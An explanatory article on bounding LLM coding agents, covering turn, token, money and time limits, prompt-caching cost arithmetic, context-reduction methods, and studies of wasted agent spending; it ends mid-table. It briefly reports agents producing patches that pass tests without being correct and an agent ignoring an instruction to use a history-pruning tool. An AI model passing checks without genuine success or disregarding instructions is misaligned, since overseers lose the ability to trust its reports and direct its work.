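# Bounded goals for coding agents: limiting cost and error in multi-step LLM pipelines

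## What does it mean to bound a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, reading code, editing it, running tests, and choosing its next action from the results. A code-completion tool stops after answering a prompt, but an agent keeps going, so something has to end its run. The survey *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong et al., 2025) describes a loop that continues until the agent completes the task or reaches a stopping condition. Bounding an agent means setting that stopping condition in advance and specifying what the agent may access or change. Without bounds, an agent can repeat itself, spend more than the task is worth, or build on an early mistake.

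In AutoGPT, an open-ended agent from 2023, the user wrote a broad objective and a model chose its own next steps toward it. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) counts it among the systems that showed both the potential of unbounded execution and how hard it is to govern.

### The loop, on a small bug

Suppose a date-parsing function in `dates.py` rejects 29 February 2024 because its author gave February 28 days in every year. A developer types the prompt "The date parser fails on leap years, please fix it."

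The model cannot access the developer's files itself. An ordinary program, the harness, sends it the prompt, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text containing a tool call, in this case a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, the leap-year test fails, and the harness adds the failure message to the history. A turn is one model call plus the tool action it requests. On the second call, the model receives the whole history, including the failure, and requests the contents of `dates.py`. On the third, it requests an edit and a fresh test run, and the tests pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix and requests no tool, so the harness ends the run.

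Anthropic's *Agent loop* documents a kit for building the company's coding agent, Claude Code, into other programs. Its example of a repair of the same size takes four turns, including the closing sentence. A cap of two turns would have stopped that run before the edit.

A run's trajectory is the full record of its model outputs, tool calls and results. The model receives that record again at each call, and providers charge for it by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Cost therefore tends to grow faster than the number of turns. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 3.7 million tokens per issue when Claude Code worked on real repository issues with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of those tokens, 98% were re-read from the prompt cache, the provider's store of already processed text, which makes repeated history cheaper.

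One agent is enough to fix a leap-year bug, but replacing a date library across two hundred files might require several. An orchestrator, which can be a program or an agent, then divides the work, assigns the pieces and decides what happens next. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for part of its task. It runs its own loop with its own history, and in Anthropic's kit it returns only its final response, so only that summary is added to the parent's history. Its spending still counts toward the parent's money cap. Ye and Tan write the general rule as Σ Rᵢ ≤ R_parent, meaning that the budgets an orchestrator gives out may not add up to more than its own.

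### The same bug as a bounded goal

The developer's prompt left nearly everything open. A bounded version could read:

- Scope: edit `dates.py` and nothing else. Reading other files is fine.
- Completion test: the leap-year test passes, and so does every test that passed before.
- Budget: 40 turns and $2, whichever runs out first.
- Exits: done, blocked, or out of budget.

"Done" means that the tests pass. "Blocked" means that the agent has hit an obstacle that more turns will not remove, such as a test that needs a password it lacks. "Out of budget" means that the harness ends the run at turn 40 or at $2 and returns the unfinished edit with its history, and a person decides whether to pay for more. "Blocked" is easy to forget, but without it, an agent that lacks the password can only guess until the budget runs out.

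Vendors now recommend roughly these parts. OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, a guide to the `/goal` command of its coding agent Codex, recommends specifying the result, what must not change, how to validate progress and when to stop. Anthropic's guide to the command of the same name in Claude Code recommends one measurable end state, a stated check, and any constraints that matter. The ways a run can stop also look similar. *Codex CLI /goal Workflows* (Vaughan, 2026) lists four for Codex: the goal is achieved, the token budget runs out, the agent is blocked, or the developer pauses or clears the goal. In Claude Code, a second, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible.

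Ye and Tan give the most formal version. Their "contract" has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource limits, time limits, success criteria and termination conditions. Each success criterion φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the satisfied criteria add up to at least a threshold θ (Σ wᵢ·1[φᵢ] ≥ θ). If the leap-year test and the older tests each have a weight of one half, and θ = 1, both must pass. The run ends as soon as it uses up its budget for any single resource, time expires, or someone cancels it, however close the work is to success. Unrecoverable errors also end a contract, though oddly the scheme has no separate end state for an agent that is blocked.

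By contrast, the goal "improve this codebase until it is good" is unbounded. Anthropic uses "improve this codebase" as its example of a prompt that can run for a long time if no limits are set. No file is off limits, no command's output can settle whether the code is good, and almost any codebase has another function that someone could tidy. The only stopping condition is the model's own judgement that it has done enough. A $2 cap would limit the cost, but nobody could tell afterwards whether the spending had achieved anything.

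A clear completion test can also save money on work that would succeed without one. Sepidband and colleagues describe an issue on which plain Claude Code made its first edit at call 29, then used 21 more calls to test and recheck the patch. With their method, the agent plans its change as an edit to a diagram of the function's branches and stops once the edited code matches the plan. It solved the same issue in 17 calls instead of 50, using 0.53 million tokens instead of 2.70 million. This is one illustrative case, and some of the saving came from planning before the edit.

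### Kinds of bound

| Bound | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Loops that repeat many small actions | A few very expensive turns |
| Tokens | Swollen histories and long outputs | Price differences between models, and between new and cached text |
| Money | The total bill, across models and subagents | A stuck agent on a cheap model, which can run for a long time |
| Time | Hung commands and stalled runs | A fast loop that spends heavily before the clock runs out |
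| Retries | The same failing action, again and again | A failing action that changes slightly at each attempt |
| Scope | Edits to files that have nothing to do with the task | Useless work inside the permitted files |

Each bound leaves different gaps, which is the reason to combine them. The leap-year goal limits turns, money and scope. Even a simple bound such as time needs a definition. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* describes two ways to measure time in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models. One counts all elapsed time, and the other excludes time spent waiting, such as when a provider refuses requests because of heavy traffic. If all elapsed time counts, an agent could use up its fifteen minutes waiting.

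Limits are also often optional. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found iteration caps and timeouts in all eight, but cost budgets in none. Elsewhere, Anthropic's kit has a money cap, and Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time for a single run. Docker's tool sets no budget by default, and if the user sets only some of the limits, the rest are unlimited.

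### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit is one that the harness or the provider enforces by stopping the run, whatever the model outputs. A soft limit is only a warning to a person or an instruction to the model. A 20-turn limit can be either. If a developer sets a maximum of 20 turns in Anthropic's kit, the loop ends there. If a user writes "or stop after 20 turns" into a `/goal`, the limit is soft, even if it usually works, because the small evaluating model judges from the conversation whether the clause applies.

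Soft limits are weak as guarantees. Ye and Tan call them best-effort, and cite earlier research in which models often overran a tight token budget stated in the prompt. They do have a use that hard limits lack, since an agent that knows it has three turns left can finish its edit instead of losing the run halfway through. The research group Epoch AI uses both kinds when it tests models. In the set-up that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes, the harness reminds the model of its remaining tokens after every turn, and forces it to submit whatever it has once it passes 2 million uncached tokens or 20 million cached ones. Epoch AI has seen models reach those ceilings only in pathological cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. (A hard limit on spending is not perfectly hard either, because the harness learns the price of a response only after it arrives.)

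### Stopping is not succeeding

In the basic loop, a run ends when the model stops requesting tools, whether it has fixed the bug or given up and written an explanation. The agent therefore needs a completion test, which should not depend on the model's own report. Claude Code's evaluating model only partly meets this standard, because it runs no commands, opens no files, and judges from what the working model has put into the conversation.

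A cap can reduce token use without making runs succeed. Ye and Tan gave 70 programming problems to a pair of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. One agent wrote code, and the other tested it and either approved it or sent it back. With a cap of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, plus running updates on the remaining budget, the pair used 3,461 tokens on average. With no token limit and up to six rounds, it used 34,606. The pair solved 37 problems under the tighter limits and 42 under the looser ones. The difference is not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

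The 90% saving probably came mostly from either the three-round limit or the budget messages, not the token cap. Capped runs averaged less than a tenth of the 50,000-token cap, with a standard deviation of only about 3,200 tokens, so few can have come near it. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the round limit and the messages.

An agent can also pass the test without succeeding. If it repairs the parser by treating every fourth year as a leap year, a test for 2024 passes, but the parser now accepts 29 February 1900, although 1900 was not a leap year. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured a similar gap between passing tests and acceptable code on real projects. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They would have rejected roughly half of those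 that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness (they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged). They rejected some patches for style and others because the code did not work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, so the result is better evidence of how far to trust a passing test than of what the models could do with a reviewer's help.

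### SWE-bench Verified and what it can show

Much of the controlled evidence on limits comes from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR's maintainers reviewed. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real GitHub issue, either a bug report or a request. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but never sees the tests that will grade it. Some of those tests fail until the issue is resolved, while the rest already pass and check that the agent's changes don't break anything else. A task counts as resolved only if both sets pass, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks that an agent resolves.

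The benchmark is no longer a reliable measure of leading models. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, not counting any faulty ones outside the audit. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from its training data. It stopped reporting scores and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken too.

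A model that partly remembers a benchmark fix will probably need fewer turns than it would on unfamiliar code, so a cap tuned on the benchmark may be too tight elsewhere. When a faulty test records a good run as a failure, the run's cost looks like waste. Comparisons between two limits, on the same tasks with the same model, should be less affected by these flaws than absolute figures for turns or dollars.

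The tasks are also short compared with the Codex goals OpenAI advertises, which run for many hours. Annotators judged that 196 of the 500 tasks would take an experienced developer less than fifteen minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. Each task also has a fixed scope and a fixed, though hidden, completion test. Someone who asks an agent to improve a codebase has specified neither, and a resolve rate gives little guidance on when that agent should stop.

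## Why does cost grow faster than the number of turns?

The harness re-sends the history on every turn, so if the agent opens a long file on turn 3, the model receives it again on every later turn, whether or not the file is still relevant. A chat works the same way but usually has far fewer turns.

Let C₀ be the starting context, meaning the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's prompt. Suppose that each turn adds *a* tokens, made up of the model's output and the tool's result. Turn *t* then sends

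C_t = C₀ + (t − 1)·a

tokens, and a run of T turns sends

T·C₀ + a·T(T − 1)/2

in total. The first part grows in step with the number of turns. The second grows roughly with its square, because T(T − 1)/2 counts every pair of a turn and an earlier turn whose text it re-reads.

With 10,000 starting tokens and 1,000 added per turn, the totals are:

- 20 turns: 20 × 10,000 + 1,000 × 190 = 390,000 tokens
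- 40 turns: 40 × 10,000 + 1,000 × 780 = 1.18 million tokens
- 80 turns: 80 × 10,000 + 1,000 × 3,160 = 3.96 million tokens

Going from 20 turns to 40 triples the total number of tokens, and going from 40 to 80 multiplies it by 3.4. In very long runs, doubling the turns nearly quadruples the tokens.

The equation is approximate because real turns differ in size, but it fits at least one set of real runs well. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao et al., 2025) examined runs of Trae Agent, an open-source coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified. The average run had 40 turns, 4,400 tokens of instructions and about 44,000 tokens of added text, or 1,100 per turn. The equation gives 1.03 million input tokens for such a run, and the paper reports 1.0 million.

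### What the prompt cache changes

At a flat $3 per million input tokens, the three runs would cost $1.17, $3.54 and $11.88. The actual bill is much lower as long as the prompt cache works. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse the stored values and process only what is new. An agent's history normally grows only at the end, so the provider can reuse the values for almost all of it.

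Anthropic charges $3 per million tokens for ordinary input to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and $0.30 for cached input. On the first turn of the worked example, all 10,000 tokens are new. On each later turn, 1,000 are new and the rest come from the cache. A 20-turn run therefore has 29,000 new input tokens (10,000 + 19 × 1,000) and 361,000 cached ones.

| Turns | New tokens | Cached tokens | New, at $3 | Cached, at $0.30 | Total input cost |
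|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29,000 | 361,000 | $0.087 | $0.108 | $0.20 |
| 40 | 49,000 | 1,131,000 | $0.147 | $0.339 | $0.49 |
| 80 | 89,000 | 3,871,000 | $0.267 | $1.161 | $1.43 |

Caching slows the growth in cost, but four times as many turns still cost about seven times as much. Re-reading makes up a little over half of the input cost at 20 turns and about four fifths at 80.

The table leaves out two charges. Anthropic charges 25% more for new text that it stores in the cache, which would bring the totals to $0.22, $0.52 and $1.50. It also charges $15 per million tokens for the model's output. Output is expensive per token, but the model writes each token only once, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of turns. There is also much less output than input. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* that the median agent call at the software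 company JetBrains sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

The discount for cached text can exceed 90%. The software vendor Respan lists cached reads at 5% of the input price for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. At 2.5%, the 80-turn run would cost about $0.56 instead of $1.43, so the worked example probably overstates the cost of re-reading on some of the newest models.

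The cache can also fail. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, stored text expires by default five minutes after the start of the last request that used it, or after an hour for a higher storage price. If a slow test suite keeps the agent waiting for six minutes before turn 40, the provider has to process 48,000 old tokens at $3 per million instead of $0.30. This adds 13 cents to a run that would otherwise have cost 49 cents. A change near the start of the history has a similar effect, because it invalidates every stored value after that point. *TraceLab*, an analysis of coding-agent workloads (2026), found high but imperfect cache hit rates, so real bills are probably somewhat higher than they would be with perfect caching.

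### Turn count and the size of tool results

A developer can try to reduce the bill by shortening the run or by shrinking what each turn adds. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) investigated which of the two accounts for more of the difference in cost between runs. They used 600 published trajectories, 150 for each combination of two harnesses (OpenHands and SWE-agent) and two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Minimax-M2.5). The data didn't include bills, so they calculated the cost by reconstructing the history at each turn and simulating a near-ideal cache.

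In the simulation, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache. Pricing every token at the full rate would have overstated the cost about sevenfold on average. The overstatement was 5.3-fold in runs of fewer than 40 turns and 8-fold in runs of more than 130. It falls to 4-fold at 90% cache efficiency and to 2.4-fold at 75%. This matters when reading claims about savings, because Kumar and Pandey found three studies of switching between models that ignored the cache discount.

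The tool results were small, with a median size between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the harness and model. Only around the top 1% were like the enormous build logs often used to argue for compressing tool output. More than half of the text tools returned came from edits, because the editing tool repeats the changed part of the file. Removing that text is risky because it is often code the agent is still working on.

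Turn count alone explained 84% of the variance in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of a run's tool results explained 4%. Part of the relationship between turn count and cost is true by definition, because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns.

Kumar and Pandey consider two of their results real findings. Cost rose with turn count to the power of 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3, and longer runs tended to have smaller tool results. The first finding seems weaker than they suggest, because they calculated costs with an equation that already includes the cost of re-reading. The data add that turns in longer runs did not shrink enough to cancel the effect of re-reading.

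The 4% describes differences between runs, not tool results' share of the bill. Tool results supplied 66 to 74% of the text added to the history. A hypothetical compressor that cut every result to a twentieth of its size, at no cost and with no harm to the work, would have saved 48 to 60%.

The published collection excludes runs that reached the maximum number of turns or that the harness ended early. This is a more serious gap for anyone setting limits, because limits are meant to stop such runs.

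### Can turns be removed safely?

Kumar and Pandey leave open whether an agent can solve the same tasks in fewer turns. Cutting turns might remove the ones in which the agent would have found its mistake.

Sepidband and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that agents can skip many turns. On 218 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Claude Haiku 4.5, their planning method used about a third as many tokens as plain Claude Code, mostly by cutting the re-reading and testing that follow the first edit. With Claude Sonnet 5, it used about three quarters as many. The resolve rate with Haiku fell from 61.0% to 58.7% or 56.4%, depending on which kind of program diagram the agent used. Neither drop is statistically significant, but with 218 tasks and one run of each, a real loss of a few points could easily go undetected.

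The better version of the planning method used 68% fewer tokens than plain Claude Code, but it would cut the bill by only about half, because most of the tokens saved were cheap cached ones. At Anthropic's list prices for Haiku 4.5, the study's token counts imply a cost of about 46 cents per task for plain Claude Code and 23 cents for the planning method.

Tool design can also shorten a run. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared agents limited to shell commands with agents that had a Python interface. The Python agents were cheaper mainly because they needed fewer model calls, not because each call cost less. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined costs that recur when an agent does one task after another in the same environment. Its controller, which runs outside the agent, cut the average token cost by 18.4 to 30.9% in Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot CLI,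 with comparable success.

### Shrinking the history

The other approach, context reduction, removes text from the history but keeps the number of turns the same. Removing a token saves more the earlier it entered the history. In the 80-turn example, the model reads a token from the first tool result once at the full input price and then 78 times at a tenth of it, so that token costs nearly nine times the full price. A token that enters just before the last turn is read only once, at full price.

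AgentDiet, a method developed by Xiao and colleagues, removes text while the agent works. After each turn, the harness checks the turn from two steps earlier. If that turn is longer than 500 tokens, a cheaper model rewrites it to remove irrelevant, repeated or outdated material. In one case, a test run had produced 1,995 tokens, mostly a list of passing tests. The rewrite kept the one failure and took 259 tokens. Because the harness changes only recent text, the cache for everything before it remains valid.

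(They first gave the agent a tool for erasing parts of its own history. It often ignored the tool and carried on with the bug, even when the instructions told it to do nothing else.)

In tests with Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two benchmarks, AgentDiet cut input tokens by 39.9 to 59.7% and total cost, including the cost of the cheaper model, by 21.1 to 35.9%. Resolve rates changed by between −1 and +2 percentage points. With Claude on SWE-bench Verified, the average cost per task fell from $0.535 to $0.422.

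The largest saving came partly from runs taking fewer turns. On the harder benchmark, Gemini often got stuck repeating invalid tool calls once its history grew long, and 66 of 300 runs reached the limit of 100 turns. With AgentDiet, only 26 did.

A much simpler method, deleting the same long, older turns without replacing them, does surprisingly well on cost. Xiao and colleagues included this "delete" baseline in a trial on 100 tasks.

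| Method | Cost, relative to the unmodified agent | Tasks resolved | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 1.00 | 65% | 39.7 |
| AgentDiet with GPT-5 mini | 0.78 | 65% | 38.9 |
| Delete | 0.66 | 58% | 45.4 |

Deletion cost less than AgentDiet, even though the agent took more turns, probably to recover the deleted information. The agent also resolved seven fewer tasks with deletion, which could be chance in a sample of 100, but if the difference is real, the saving isn't worth it. Kumar and Pandey describe deletion and the best learned reducer as almost equal in cost, at 0.655 and 0.652, but the second figure leaves out the reducer's own calls, which add another 0.148. On these numbers, the case for AgentDiet over deletion depends on it resolving more tasks.

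AgentDiet's savings have not carried over reliably to another harness. When Sepidband and colleagues rebuilt it in Claude Code, it used between 0.79 and 1.13 times as many tokens as the plain agent. Even the best result, a 21% cut in tokens, may have cost more money. With Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, AgentDiet saved about 935,000 cached tokens per task, worth roughly 9 cents, but produced about 60,000 extra output tokens, which would cost 30 cents at Haiku's price or 12 cents at GPT-5 mini's. These costs are estimates because Sepidband and colleagues counted tokens, not dollars.

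### A measured case of fewer tokens and a higher bill

*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) measured the cost of running Claude Code on 103 tasks using Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, with and without several tools meant to save tokens. The most aggressive compressor removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool output, but the cost rose by 6.8% (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 11.3%). Success rates hardly differed.

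There was little to save. These runs averaged only about 4.5 turns, so the harness's instructions and tool descriptions made up about three quarters of the cost, and tool output about 3.3%. Removing 38.4% of the tool output saves at most 1.3% of the bill, and a small change in the agent's behaviour can easily cancel that. In longer runs, such as those in *TurnCost*, tool results make up far more of the history, so the possible saving is larger.

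Agarwal and colleagues cite the 6.8% increase and attribute it to the extra turns that the agent spent on diagnosis and on re-reading what the compressor had removed. In the original study, Weinberger and Hozez found that the agent spent less on searching for code and more on diagnosis and testing, and that it made its first edit about one turn later, but they call these associations, not a proven cause. Of the 100 tasks where they compared token savings with cost, 87 had almost no compression, so missing text can't easily explain the whole increase.

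Compression can also introduce errors. In an earlier round of the same project, the agent piped search results into a shell command that counted matching lines. The compressor had replaced those lines with a summary, so the command gave a wrong count without reporting an error. In a separate test on 40 Go tasks, compression cut the cost by 59%, but the number of patches that could be applied fell from 27 to 15. Each edit had to quote the existing code exactly, and the compressor had altered or dropped some of it.

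The same tool can have opposite effects on cost in different harnesses. Headroom, a program that sits between the agent and the provider, raised costs by 48% in Claude Code but lowered estimated costs by 12% on 40 tasks in Codex, although the Codex runs took more than three times as long. A token-saving tool therefore needs testing in the harness where it will run, and the useful measure is the total bill, including failed runs, divided by the number of tasks solved.

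### Handing a tool result to a cheaper model

Instead of rewriting old turns, a harness can ask a cheaper model to summarise a tool result and put only the summary in the main model's history. The cheaper model charges once for reading the result. The main model then saves a cached read of the removed text on every remaining turn. If the summary is very short and the instructions to the cheaper model are negligible, Kumar and Pandey show that the exchange pays for itself when

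remaining turns > cheaper model's input price ÷ main model's cached-read price.

With a cheaper model at $0.15 per million tokens and a main model whose cached reads cost $0.30, the threshold is half a turn, so one remaining turn is enough. If cached reads cost only 2.5% of a $3 input price, or $0.075, the threshold rises to two turns. The rule omits the main model's full input price, which a developer would probably look at first. It is slightly too strict, because a summary that arrives in time also avoids the main model's first read of the result at full price. For small results it is too lenient, since the instructions may be longer than the text to be summarised.

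Meeting the threshold does not guarantee a large saving. Cutting a 200-token result to 10 tokens with 50 turns left saves less than a third of a cent. In the simulation of 600 runs, handing over nearly every result saved 11 to 19%, and cutting results short saved almost exactly the same. When the harness handed over only the largest results, the saving shrank towards zero, and in two of the four combinations of harness and model the cost went up. Large results were rare, and some came too late in the run to save as much as the extra call cost. The simulation could not show whether either method would have changed the number of tasks solved.

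Running a whole turn on the cheaper model can cost more for input, because that model has no cache of the conversation and must process all of it at full price. At turn 40 of the worked example, input would cost about 1.7 cents on the main model. The same 49,000 tokens would cost 2.9 cents on a model with a list price 80% lower, at $0.60 per million tokens. The full-price charge also applies when a harness switches models after a timeout. For a single turn late in a run, switching saves on input only if the new model's full price is below the old model's cached price.

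## How much of what agents spend is wasted?

An agent that opens the same file twice may be going in circles, or it may be checking its own edit, and the bill looks the same either way. To measure waste, researchers have to choose something they can count. Most studies count one of three things:

- Spending on failed runs: the share of tokens or dollars that went to runs whose final code failed the tests.
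- Repeated actions: reading an unchanged file again, running the same search twice, or making an edit that changes nothing.
- Work after a correct solution exists: everything the agent does after the first version of the code that passes. To find that version, someone has to test every intermediate version after the run.

These overlap, since a failed run can also be full of repeated reads, so it would be a mistake to add the percentages together.

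Under a stricter definition, spending is wasted only if the agent could have got the same result for less. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) calls a change to a prompt wasteful only if, on several tasks, it raises the median use of reasoning tokens to more than 1.5 times the baseline with no material gain in success. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) classed about 18% of output tokens as waste across six models. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent wasted more output tokens than another agent used in total to solve the task. The 18% covers only output tokens, and most of the tokens in a long run are input, so it is not a share of the total bill.

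### Spending varies widely, even on the same task

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest data on spending in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran eight models in the OpenHands harness four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, all older than the leading models of December 2026.

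An average run used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn coding question, and about 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code. Most of the extra tokens were input, mainly re-sent history. These ratios don't measure waste, because neither the question nor the chat produces a repaired repository.

When one model attempted the same task four times, the most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. At the extreme, two runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30.

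Human ratings of difficulty do not predict token use well. Bai and colleagues compared the benchmark annotators' time estimates with token use and found a Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree perfectly. With the usual correction for ties, this means that in pairs of tasks with different ratings, the one rated harder used more tokens about 70% of the time. Of the tasks rated at under fifteen minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly.

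### Do expensive runs succeed more often?

Tasks that used more tokens had lower success rates, but this is poor evidence of waste, because hard tasks both use more tokens and fail more often. Suppose an agent spends 20 cents on each easy bug and solves 90% of them, and spends $2 on each hard bug and solves 30%. The expensive runs would fail far more often even if the agent wasted no tokens.

Comparing runs of the same task removes this problem because the difficulty doesn't change. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs of a task by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In places they describe accuracy as falling at the highest cost, and it did fall when they ranked the runs by output tokens alone. The expensive runs also had many more repeated views and edits of the same file.

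This is good evidence that high spending doesn't reflect more thorough work that pays off, but it doesn't show that a cap would be harmless. Nobody set how much each run would spend, and a run may be long because the agent had to recover from an early mistake. If such a run succeeds at twice the cost of the cheapest one, a cap at the cheapest run's cost would probably have made it fail.

The pattern is similar on much longer tasks, although the evidence is weaker. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 large projects, such as writing a C compiler in Rust, that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. They ran 13 combinations of harness and model, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, five times on each project. The median run used 7.6 million tokens, but a few enormous runs, the largest of 877 million, raised the mean to 27.2 million.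 Every combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts.

Within each project, they ranked the runs by token use and divided them into fifths. The fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. With roughly 260 runs in each fifth, a gap of three points could easily be chance. The fifths also mix harnesses and models. The median run with GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in a harness called Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. Still, nothing here suggests that using more tokens made a run more likely to pass.

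### What failed runs cost

Li and colleagues profiled 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of six repositories, before they built their TokenEconomizer controller. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.8 once on each task. The ten failed runs accounted for 17% of the tasks but 32% of the spending, so a failed run cost on average about 2.4 times as much as a successful one.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven harnesses and five models on a single software task. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, and the median completed run used 81,510. Task difficulty probably explains part of the gap in the 60-task profile, but it can't explain this gap, because every run had the same task. Weaker models or harnesses could explain some of it.

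In the 16,000 runs, all eight models solved the same 230 of the 500 tasks, and none solved another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 unsolved tasks than on the 230 solved ones. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognise a task they cannot solve, so they keep exploring and retrying. OpenAI found faulty tests in many of the benchmark's hardest tasks, and some of the 100 unsolved tasks may have had them too, in which case some of the tokens used in failed runs produced correct code.

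The harness can matter as much as the model. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 runs in which agents had to find a security flaw in a C or C++ project and build an input that crashed the program. Three of the four harnesses used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same ten tasks. The table gives the results without any added cost-saving method.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
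|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

EnIGMA and Cybench truncate long histories, which may have forced the agent to repeat earlier analysis. Lu and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and each harness attempted each task once. Still, it seems wrong to treat the cost of a failed run as a fixed property of the task or the model.

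### Repeated reading and other repeated actions

Agents usually use more tokens to find and understand code than for anything else, so reading is an obvious place to look for waste. Lu and colleagues sorted 776.6 million tokens by the purpose of each turn. Locating and understanding code took 43.1%, and reasoning about a suspected flaw took another 17.3%. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large changes to big software systems, locating code used more uncached input than any other phase for 26 of 28 agents.

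Neither result shows how much of the reading was unnecessary. The shares in the security study include re-sent history and depend heavily on how the researchers labeled the agents' work. Moving the boundary between understanding code and reasoning about a flaw reduced the share for understanding code from 55.8% to 43.1%.

Desai and colleagues found that 32% of tool calls in Terminus 2 repeated an earlier call with exactly the same arguments, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Many of these repeats were probably useful, because an agent that reruns the tests after an edit makes the same call but gets new information. A narrower count, of only duplicate file reads and edits that changed nothing, was 6 to 18% of tool calls, depending on the harness. Some of those reads may also have been useful because they followed an edit, and the count measures the share of calls rather than the share of spending.

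Long streaks of identical calls are a worse sign. One agent made the same call 877 times in a row. Claude Code's pass rate was 41.9% in runs with the shortest streaks and 3.2% in runs with the longest. The streaks may not have caused the failures, since an agent that is already stuck is more likely to repeat itself.

One experiment gives a rough idea of how many tokens repeated reading uses. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in how clean the code was, then ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times on each version. The pass rate was the same on both. On the cleaner code, the agent returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, but it used only 7 to 8% fewer tokens.

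If the whole saving came from those missing visits, all such visits together would account for roughly a quarter of the tokens, and the true share is probably smaller. (Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to measure cleanliness.)

Some repetition is visible only across runs. An agent usually starts each task with an empty history, so it has to find out again how to run the project's tests. Li and colleagues matched each tool call against earlier tasks in the same repository. On the second and third tasks, 14% of calls repeated an earlier action, and after five or more tasks this rose to 30%. Only 7% matched actions from a different repository. The harness also sent descriptions of 23 tools to the model on every turn, and the agent never called 16 of them across the 60 tasks.

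### Work after the first correct solution

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) had five models attempt 100 programming-contest problems in each of four languages (Python, Java, Rust and OCaml), for 2,000 runs in all. They gave the agents every test and a script to run them. They also told the agents that no other tests mattered and that they should submit as soon as the script passed. Afterwards, the researchers tested every intermediate solution to find the first correct one in each run. The table shows the medians for successful runs in Python.

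| Model | Output tokens up to the first correct solution | Output tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 1,820 | 3,628 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1,756 | 294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 878 | 104 |
| GLM-5.2 | 758 | 117 |
| GPT-5.5 | 606 | 42 |

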